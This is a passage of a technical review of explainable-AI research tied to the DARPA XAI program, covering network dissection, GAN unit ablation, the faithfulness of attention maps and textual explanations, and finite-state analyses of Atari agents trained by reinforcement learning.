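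Early layers contained mostly color and texture units, while object and part units were more common in later layers. These counts supported the usual picture of a trained network. The units also depended on the network's task. Networks that classified scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, had units for more concepts than networks that classified objects. A network trained to add color to black-and-white photographs had almost no color units, presumably because its input contained no color.

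Bau and colleagues found that training had aligned many concepts with single units, at least in AlexNet. They were testing a 2013 report by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures of units were just as interpretable as the units themselves, which had cast doubt on naming single units. When they replaced AlexNet's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The replacement was a mathematical rotation, so it lost no information, and a matching change to the next layer would leave every output of the network unchanged. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in how readable their units are.

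### Who paid for it

The acknowledgements in the 2017 conference paper credit the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship and several companies, but not DARPA. The paper appeared in April 2017, a month before the program began. The method was therefore earlier MIT work that the Raytheon BBN team brought into the program.

The journal version, from that November, does credit the XAI program. It gives the same contract number as the BBN team's retrospective, *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), which two of the MIT researchers, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, co-wrote. The extended analysis and the studies that followed can therefore be credited to the program, but not the original idea.

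### GAN dissection

A matching name doesn't prove that a unit has any effect. A unit may become active whenever a picture contains a tree, yet contribute nothing to what the network does with trees. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which acknowledges the XAI program, tested for such effects in networks that generate images.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. After training, the generator can produce realistic churches or kitchens without being given labels for objects such as doors or stoves. Changing a unit in the middle of the generator changes the finished image, so the unit's effect is easy to see.

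The method first matches units to concepts, as in network dissection. Generated images come without labels, so a separate segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a class such as "tree", has to provide them. The researchers then force a set of units off by setting their activations to zero, or on by setting them to the average value they have where the object is present. The difference between the two resulting pictures gives the average causal effect of the units U on the class c:

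$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here x_i is the image with the units on, x_a is the image with them off, and s_c records whether the segmentation model finds the class at a given place. If the model finds trees at 30% of places with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is 0.25. The researchers also divide the effect by how common the class is, so they can compare the effect on doors with the effect on trees.

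One unit is rarely enough to produce an object, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from a layer of 512, too many to test. The researchers instead give each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to force it. They use gradients to adjust the coefficients to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large values, and keep the 20 units with the highest coefficients.

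In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs got smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues guess that objects are hard to remove when the training photographs almost always contain them.

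The effect of switching units on depended heavily on the surroundings. The same 20 "door" units, forced to the same values, produced doors that suited each building in size, angle and style, but produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. In those places the change still reached later layers, but its effect on them was weaker. The researchers could not say how the later layers suppressed it.

The most practical result was the removal of defects. Some units were active mainly where the pictures had ugly smears and distortions. For each of the 512 units in one layer, a person looked at the ten images that activated it most, and needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 bad units. Switching those off gave these results:

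| Images | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | Share of comparisons in which people found the altered image more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | Not applicable |
| 20 defect units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. The control with random units rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units would help. But the researchers calculated the distance on 10,000 images that strongly activated the defect units, so the gain for the generator's output as a whole was probably smaller. They also tried to find the defect units automatically, by measuring the quality of the images that activated each unit most. Ten of the 20 worst units by this measure were also on the list made by people.

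The approach depends on how accurate its segmentation model is and which labels it has. When the researchers applied it to an older GAN that generated less realistic bedrooms, the segmentation model mislabeled the distorted images, and units were reported for "sky" and "ground". In a generator of living rooms, one unit consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, but it got no name because the segmentation model had no label for them.

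### Do the named units matter?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised a serious objection to studying single units in classifiers. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, measured how selective each unit was for one class:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the unit responds to a single class. The researchers then removed units one at a time by setting them to zero, and recorded how much worse the network performed.

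Removing the most selective units did not cause the most damage, as would be expected if those units were the most important. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for small color photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Results were similar in a 50-layer ImageNet network. The researchers also found that networks that had memorized their training data depended more on single units than networks that generalized well. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods based on studying them could be misleading.

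The MIT group responded with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which the XAI program partly funded. They repeated the removals but measured the effect on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

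Both groups could be right, because losing one class barely changes overall accuracy. If a network has 365 equally common classes and completely loses the ability to recognize one of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, but found it a good guide to the damage to the worst-affected class.

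The second measure calls for a little caution because each class had only 200 test images, so the largest of 365 drops would look substantial partly by luck. A comparison with random mixtures of units is better evidence, since luck should inflate their largest drops too. Removing a real unit did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random mixture did. Removing a class's five most important units, chosen one after another, lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, while removing random units barely lowered it.

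Bau, Zhu and colleagues extended this work to VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained on the same 365 kinds of places. Their PNAS paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), also acknowledges the XAI program. This time a segmentation model labeled the images, and the threshold for a unit's activation was 1% instead of 0.5%. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors.

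The researchers ranked the units by how much the removal of each one hurt the recognition of a particular class. For ski resorts, the top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed whole groups of units, without retraining, and tested the network on new images:

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other places (chance is 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
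|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of this layer's 512 units therefore accounted for nearly all of its ability to recognize ski resorts, and contributed little to the other classes taken together. Across all 365 classes, removing the top 20 units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

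The ranking used only damage, not names, so these figures alone don't show that the named units are the important ones. Bau and colleagues separately found that units among the top four for many classes tended to match a concept more closely than units that mattered to one class or none. This is roughly what one would expect if the network recognizes places partly by the objects in them, since snow and trees help identify many kinds of places. The finding also fits the DeepMind results, because a tree unit is selective for trees but not for any single class of place. Morcos and colleagues had cautioned that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

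The same units also helped explain an attack on the classifier. The researchers changed a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network labeled it a bedroom. The attack lowered the activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of the units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those the researchers had identified, by removing units, as important for the true class and the false one.

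### One unit, several concepts

Removing a unit shows whether it matters, but not whether its name is right. The 2017 paper acknowledges that one unit may detect several concepts, but labels each unit with only the best match. Its examples include a unit in the network GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. "Animal with four legs" might be a fair name for the first, but it is hard to think of one for the second. If removing such a unit makes the network worse at recognizing airfields, that does not show what else the unit was doing.

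Even good matches between units and concepts are loose. The airplane unit in the PNAS study had an overlap of only 0.09 with airplanes. The researchers also used the unit's peak activation to pick out airplanes in ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, and got 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That is strong evidence that "airplane" is a sensible name for the unit, but it leaves much of the unit's activity undescribed.

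Concepts are also spread over several units. In a generator of kitchen images, a unit for windows predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy, yet the generator often drew windows while that unit was inactive. In a generator of church images, removing the 20 units that best matched trees eliminated only 53.3% of the tree pixels, though it revealed plausible walls and windows behind them. Network dissection can't identify a group of units that jointly represent a concept, according to the journal version of the paper. Later researchers widened the search, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also counts weighted combinations of neurons as units.

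Setting units to zero also raises a technical problem like the one with masked photographs, because the altered network is not the one that training produced. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, so the measured importance of a unit depends on what replaces its activation. Comparisons between units in the same experiment are probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

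### From named units to an explanation

DARPA wanted explanations of particular decisions, and a list of names for 512 units is not one. Zhou, Bau and colleagues bridged the gap with a simple classifier on top of the network's last convolutional layer. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the units' activations,

$$s=\sum_n w_n x_n$$

so the contribution of unit n is its weight w_n times its activation x_n. Listing the names of the units with the largest contributions gives a short explanation. For a photograph that the classifier labeled "gardening", the list was person, arm, plate and potted plant. Another photograph of gardening got the label "cutting vegetables", and the list suggested why: a table unit had responded to the ground. The contributions are exact for this final sum, although the names are still approximate.

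The BBN team planned to turn such names into sentences in its question-answering system. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". That sentence is faithful only if the unit named "wheel" responds to wheels and also influenced the answer. Ferguson and colleagues report that the team's static explanations, including lists of feature names, had only limited positive effects on users.

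## Explanations in words and attention maps, 2017–2021

The BBN team planned to build its sentences from the names of units. Researchers at Berkeley instead trained networks to write explanations, using sentences written by people as examples. Much of their work, like BBN's, dealt with visual question answering (VQA), in which a system receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "Is this a healthy meal?", and picks an answer.

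Most of these systems use attention. The network turns the image into a grid of regions, each described by a list of numbers xᵢ. It then gives each region a weight αᵢ and passes on the weighted sum:

$$y=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i=1$$

If the region with a hot dog has a weight of 0.6 and the region with a napkin has 0.1, the hot dog's numbers count six times as much. An attention map displays these weights over the photograph. Producing the map takes little extra computation because the network computes the weights anyway, whereas RISE has to run the classifier thousands of times.

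### Justifying an answer and pointing to the evidence

In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues built a model that writes a reason for its answer and highlights the evidence. They first collected reasons from people, because no suitable dataset existed.

VQA-X contains almost 42,000 written explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. The researchers favored questions that, according to earlier annotations, a person has to be at least nine years old to answer, because simpler questions, such as what color a banana is, leave little to explain. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, which makes it easier to spot a generic explanation. ACT-X covers 18,030 photographs of 397 activities, with three explanations for each photograph. The annotators had to explain how they could tell what the person was doing,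 in at least ten words and without naming the activity. For some of the photographs in both datasets, people also outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

The model, PJ-X (for "pointing and justification"), works in three steps:

1. The answering part computes an attention map and picks an answer.
2. The explanation part takes the image, the question and that answer, and computes a second attention map.
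3. A text-generating network takes the features weighted by the second map, along with the question and answer, and writes a sentence one word at a time.

PJ-X was not trained on the outlines. It learned to point only because a good second attention map helped it write sentences like the ones people had written.

When PJ-X had answered correctly, judges compared its written explanation with a human one. They rated PJ-X's as equal or better in 45.1% of cases on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X. Without the second attention map, the figures were 40.1% and 21.4%. A version trained on ordinary image descriptions instead of explanations got 34.5% and 22.9%.

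The second map also agreed better with the outlines than the first. Its rank correlation with them was 0.34 on VQA-X, compared with 0.22 for the first map, and 0.39 on ACT-X, compared with 0.01. But the first map helped produce the answer, and the second, which people would find more convincing, did not. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision.

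The sentences have the same problem. A VQA model might answer "no" to the question about the healthy meal only because "no" was the usual answer to such questions in training. The explanation part could still point to the hot dog and mention it, giving an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the model had answered correctly, which it had in half the cases. Their accuracy rose from 57.5% without an explanation to 70.0% with one on VQA-X, and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X. But the participants saw the correct answer along with the explanation. If the correct activity was mowing and the written explanation gave reasons for vacuuming, they could tell the model was wrong without learning anything about how it worked.

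The 2016 version appeared five months before the program began, so the idea did not come from the program. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag*, a catalog of the program's software and data, links the work to the program by including both datasets.

### Explaining a driving decision

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) applied similar methods to driving, with support from the XAI program. They showed dashcam videos of human drivers to online workers who knew US traffic rules, and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. For each action, the workers typed what the driver did and why, for example "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". The workers had to guess the reasons, since the drivers never gave any. The resulting dataset, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), covers 77 hours of driving in 6,984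 videos, with more than 26,000 annotated actions.

The researchers trained a controller to predict the car's acceleration and change of course from the video, using attention over image regions. A second network then described the action and gave a reason. Kim and colleagues distinguished rationalizations, which justify behavior after the fact, from introspective explanations, which depend on the controller's internal state. They compared three versions:

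- In the rationalization version, the text network computes its own attention map without restriction.
- In the strongly aligned version, it has to use the image features as the controller weighted them.
- In the weakly aligned version, it computes its own map but pays a penalty for departing from the controller's.

All three receive the controller's predicted acceleration and course. The penalty in the weakly aligned version is

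$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,(\log\alpha^c_{t,i}-\log\alpha^j_{t,i})$$

where αᶜ is the controller's weight for region i at time t, αʲ is the text network's weight, and λₐ sets the strength of the penalty. If the controller puts 0.8 on a traffic light and 0.2 on the road, while the text network puts 0.5 on each, the inner sum is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. It is zero when the maps match.

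| Version | Similarity to the workers' reasons (CIDEr-D, higher is better) | Reasons that judges rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 69.5 | 66.0% |

These differences are less impressive than they look. The judges rated 250 clips, so the weakly aligned version beat the rationalizations by only five. The aligned versions in the table also used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. Without that change, their similarity scores were 62.2 and 64.2, much closer to the 62.0 for rationalizations. Concentrating attention also made the controller slightly less accurate.

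Neither measure tests faithfulness, because the workers and judges knew nothing about the controller. If the controller had braked because of a shadow, a sentence mentioning the shadow would probably have counted as a mistake. The best evidence that alignment helps is an example in which the controller attended to the vehicle ahead. The aligned networks explained that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unrestricted one wrote that the car was turning right.

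Other researchers have used BDD-X widely. The 2024 review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* describes BDD-OIA, which took complicated scenes from BDD-X and added explanations about the objects that influence a decision. The review also warns that decisions and explanations in this line of work do not necessarily correlate. *X-Blocks* (2026) calls BDD-X a benchmark for explainable automated vehicles, but uses only its text to study how people phrase driving explanations.

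### A driver that takes advice

The Berkeley group then made words part of the driving process. *Grounding Human To Vehicle Advice for Self Driving Vehicles* (2019) had presented a controller that could use a passenger's remarks, such as a warning about a pedestrian. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, wanted the system to learn general rules in advance, such as slowing down when the road is wet. Their "advisable" driver, also funded by the XAI program, has four parts:

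1. A vision network identifies roads, cars, pedestrians and other objects.
2. A text network writes an observation, such as "The road is wet".
3. Another text network turns the observation into a command, such as "Slow down".
4. The controller uses the image and the command to predict the car's path over the next three seconds.

BDD-X supplied the training data. The workers' reasons served as observations, and their descriptions of the actions served as commands. The median error of the predicted path was 0.65 meters, compared with 1.35 meters for a controller that accepted one of four fixed commands, such as turning or parking. Part of this gain came from the improved vision network, without which the error was 0.81 meters.

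In this design, the command is more likely to be a faithful explanation than a sentence written afterwards, because the controller receives it before acting. But the controller also receives the image, so the command may have little effect on its actions.

The researchers then tested the driver in a simulator. It failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. It failed less often when they supplied the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". This advice described what was in front of the driver at that moment, so the test gave little evidence about the general rules the driver had learned.

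DARPA later called it intriguing that, in this study, the car's taking advice improved trust beyond what explanations did. The evidence for that is thin. According to the paper's *Supplemental Material*, the study had 20 participants, recruited online, in two groups of ten. One group saw only how the car behaved. The other also saw attention maps and written explanations, and saw the car before and after it received advice. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. Explanations raised trust slightly, and a demonstration of advice raised it considerably more.

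The participants watched a car that had failed to stop do better after someone else advised it, so they may have trusted it more because it drove better. The same ten people rated the explanations and the advice, so order and their beliefs about what the researchers wanted could have affected the comparison. The study measured how much people trusted the car, not whether they trusted it only when it was going to drive correctly.

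### Splitting a question into steps

Berkeley also worked on neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues there had introduced before the program. These networks divide a question into smaller tasks and assign each to a module, which is itself a small network. To answer "What color is the ball to the left of the dog?", one module finds the dog, another shifts attention to its left, a third finds the ball there and a fourth names the color. Each of the first three modules passes an attention map to the next.

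A user can use these maps to find where an answer went wrong. If the first map highlights a cat, the mistake happened before the network got to the ball. The XAITK entry describes the method as salience in several steps.

The maps are part of the computation that produces the answer, unlike the second map in PJ-X, which comes after the answer. The module names still need testing, as the labels on named units do. If training checks only the final answer, the "find" module may not do only what its name suggests, and a later module may do most of the computation.

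### SRI's error maps

An attention map can highlight the right object even when the system's answer is wrong. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a visual question answering (VQA) system that called a dump truck a pickup while attending to the truck. The paper comes from SRI and acknowledges the XAI program.

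The researchers asked people to predict whether their visual question answering (VQA) system would answer a question correctly. Attention maps didn't help people predict this, as they were right 57.2% of the time without the maps and 56.9% with them. People tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted relevant regions, but this was a poor clue because the maps agreed with where people look about equally well for correct answers (a correlation of 0.32) and wrong ones (0.31).

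The team therefore trained a second network to predict whether the VQA system would fail. The team then used Grad-CAM to show which parts of the image contributed to a prediction of failure, and called the result an error map. If the error map highlights the truck, the user can see that the system may misread it, even though the system's attention is in the right place.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
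|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Standard attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Attention map selected for helpfulness, plus error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Attention map trained to resemble human attention, plus error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The gain was about three percentage points. The paper's headline figure of a 30% improvement refers to cases with helpful maps. In the third row of the table, people caught more failures but also doubted more correct answers, so part of the effect was greater suspicion. The fourth row is better evidence because accuracy rose in both columns.

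Ray and colleagues say they aimed for helpfulness instead of faithfulness. An error map explains a second network, which predicts when the VQA system will fail and may rely on different evidence from that system. They made a fake attention map that highlighted the center of the image when the second network expected a correct answer and random places when it didn't. The fake map scored 14.5 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, while the real error map scored 4.9.

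The second network predicted success or failure with about 70% accuracy, while people using its maps reached 60%. Telling users when an answer was probably wrong might have helped them more than the maps did.

### BBN's EQUAS

The BBN team's EQUAS (Explainable QUestion Answering System) showed users heat maps, English sentences and lists of named features. Ferguson and colleagues found that these explanations helped people judge the system's general competence, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would answer a particular question correctly. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), co-written by Devi Parikh of the BBN team, had found that people could predict a visual question answering (VQA) model better than chance, and improved with practice, but that the existing kinds of explanation didn't help.

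The BBN team then tried explaining the system as a whole. After exploring its answers, team members wrote a few rules by hand, which anyone with access to those answers could have done. For example, the system was almost always right if the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. In an online experiment with about 200 people in each group, these rules raised the accuracy of people's predictions from 61.4% to 63.9%, a gain close to that from SRI's maps.

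Explanations had a larger effect when the goal was to teach people about the world. The team took photographs of two similar bird species and found pairs of regions that, when swapped, pushed the classifier towards the other species. People who studied these pairs later identified 78.8% of birds correctly, compared with 74.3% of those who studied Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% of those given no explanation. This shows that the pairs helped people learn to identify birds, but not that people understood the classifier.

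BBN's partners also used explanations to improve the systems. One method took explanations from VQA-X for several possible answers and checked which explanation fit the image best. This raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for one VQA system and 1.2 for a stronger one. Another method trained a network to rely on the same image regions as people, using human attention maps for only 6% of the training data. The network scored 46.7% on a test designed to catch systems that guess from the question's wording, compared with 41.2% for existing approaches built on the same base network.

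By the end of the program, the team had turned to explanations that users could edit to change what a system does. In early tests, a navigation agent's score for following instructions rose from 60.2% to 69.0% when people chose the best of five routes it proposed. But when people chose which feature an image detector should count against a match, they picked a useful one only 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice, and their mistakes nearly canceled out the benefit of their useful choices.

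### Do attention weights explain a decision?

In 2019, two papers on text classifiers started a public dispute over using attention as explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a decision, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the decision.

For the first test, they compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The main model was a recurrent network that read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers for each word. On IMDb movie reviews, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37 for this model and 0.65 for a simpler one that processed each word separately, where 1 means perfect agreement. The recurrent network's correlation was probably lower because it mixes information from the whole sentence into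 each word's numbers, so a high weight on "waste" may partly reflect other words.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found very different weights that emphasized "was" but gave the same score of 0.01, which means strongly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of just 0.006. This can happen if the model's numbers for most of the words already reflect the whole review's sentiment, because any weighted average of similar numbers gives about the same result.

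Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one.

They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones and retrained the model. Performance hardly changed on two news datasets, so these tasks were of little use for studying attention. In identifying patients with diabetes from hospital records, the model's F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and is at best 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

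They then trained an adversary, a complete model that had to make predictions similar to the original model's while using attention weights as different as possible. To compare the two sets of weights, they gave each to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
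|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were much less useful than the original ones. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This is a weaker claim than the one Jain and Wallace mainly disputed, that the weights show what caused a particular decision.

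*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should use attention when saliency methods are designed for that purpose. Saliency methods have their own problems, but they do measure how the output responds to the input. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to be resolved soon.

The dispute affects the program's attention maps more than its other explanations. PJ-X's second map at best explains the sentence, so it was never good evidence about the answer. The dispute matters more for the driving work, because a sentence aligned with the controller's attention is faithful only if the attention itself is. Kim and colleagues argued that image regions outside the controller's attention cannot affect its output. But they acknowledged that regions inside it may have no effect, and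 that an earlier method for filtering out such regions had removed about 60% of the high-attention pixels. They left that filtering for future work. SRI's standard maps have a similar weakness, since they average weights from the last of four attention layers, after the earlier layers have mixed information from different regions.

The 2019 experiments mean that the maps for images and driving needed a separate test of faithfulness, such as the deletion test. The experiments used text, so they don't prove that those maps were wrong. Zhu, who had led the program's UCLA team, later studied attention maps with Akula in *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022). Their experiments with people covered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded that even for those tasks, attention maps were not suitable explanations for increasing human trust and reliance.

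## Explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, 2018–2021

Berkeley's driving controllers learned by copying human drivers, but several other teams worked on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent acts in a game or simulator without being told the right action, gets a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its network to collect more reward.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. An action value, written Q, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, give the usual formula:

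$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, π is the policy and R is the reward. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Some agents, such as DQN (deep Q-network), estimate Q for every available action and take the action with the highest Q. Others, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), learn the policy directly.

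Agents trained by reinforcement learning are harder to explain than classifiers because an action may depend on input from many frames earlier, and its reward may come hundreds of steps later.

### Saliency maps for Atari agents

At Oregon State, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted saliency maps to agents that play Atari video games from the screen. Their network had two outputs: an actor, which scores each action, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The method blurs a small round region of the current frame and measures how much the output changes:

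$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M(i,j))+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\lVert\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

Here I_t is the frame at time t, A(I_t) is a blurred copy, and M(i, j) is a soft-edged spot centered on pixel (i, j), so Φ is the frame with only that spot blurred. π_u is the actor's list of action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. I′ is the sequence of frames I with the last frame blurred at that spot. If blurring the ball changes the scores for "up", "down" and "stay" from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the importance of that spot is ½ × (1² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.625. A similar map for the critic is computed from the change in its value estimate.

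The researchers computed this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 blurred copies of each 80-by-80-pixel frame.

The maps changed the researchers' account of how one agent played Pong. It beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching the games, the researchers had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves that worked against this particular opponent. However, blurring one frame leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames intact, so the ball may have scored low because its path was already in memory.

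Better evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled what the agents could rely on. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to imitate that strong agent. Control agents got random hint pixels. The two groups could not be told apart by their play, but in all three games tested the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. In a survey of 31 students, the maps also helped them choose the more robust agent.

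The maps also helped with debugging. Some half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps showed that the agents were attending to the corridors, not the ghosts. The researchers then noticed that being caught carried a reward of zero, so the agents had no direct penalty to learn from.

The paper counts as program output because it credits a DARPA contract, and Gunning and Aha mention saliency for sequential decisions as part of the Oregon State project.

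### Turning a recurrent network into a small machine

Many of these agents use recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. Greydanus's maps mostly leave that memory out. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted the whole agent into a Moore machine, a diagram with a limited number of states. Each state has one action attached to it, and arrows show which state comes next after each possible observation. The conversion has five steps:

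1. Run the trained agent and record its memory and the features it extracts from the screen at every step.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features, that compress each list of numbers into a short code and then reconstruct it. Every element of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert these networks into the agent, so that all information passes through the codes. If the agent plays worse, train it further to match the original agent's action probabilities.
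4. Run the agent again and treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct feature code as an observation. Record which state follows which.
5. Merge states and observations that make no difference to the machine's behavior, using a standard algorithm from 1959.

A code of four elements can take 3⁴ = 81 values, and each additional element triples the number. The machine contains only the codes that occur.

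The researchers tested the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. One task required only the current observation, one only counting steps, and one both. The converted agents scored perfectly in every setting but one, where they reached 98%, and the method recovered the correct machines. For a perfect Pong agent, the final machine had just three states and ten observations. Some Atari agents turned out to make no meaningful use of their memory, while others ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of moves.

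A small machine can still be hard to read. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that the merging step combined game situations that look entirely different to a person, because it preserves behavior without regard to meaning. They went back to the unmerged machines, which had hundreds or thousands of states, and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long chain of states without branches with a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

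They then deleted all but one branch at a decision point and checked whether the agent still scored as well. The table gives the results for the shorter of the two code lengths they tried.

| Environment | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
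| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

All seven Atari agents could play just as well without any information from the screen because the games were deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same game. This also explains how a Pong agent can appear to need no memory in one analysis and no screen in another. If the frames always come in the same order, the agent's play can be described either as reactions to the screen or as a fixed sequence of moves.

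The result is a problem for saliency maps. Before the pruning, some of these agents took different branches for different frames, so a faithful map would have highlighted the pixels responsible, even though the choice of branch had no effect on the score. Greydanus and colleagues had interpreted their Space Invaders maps as showing a sophisticated aiming strategy. Their agent was not one of these and may really have aimed, but the maps alone are not enough to rule out that it was following a script.

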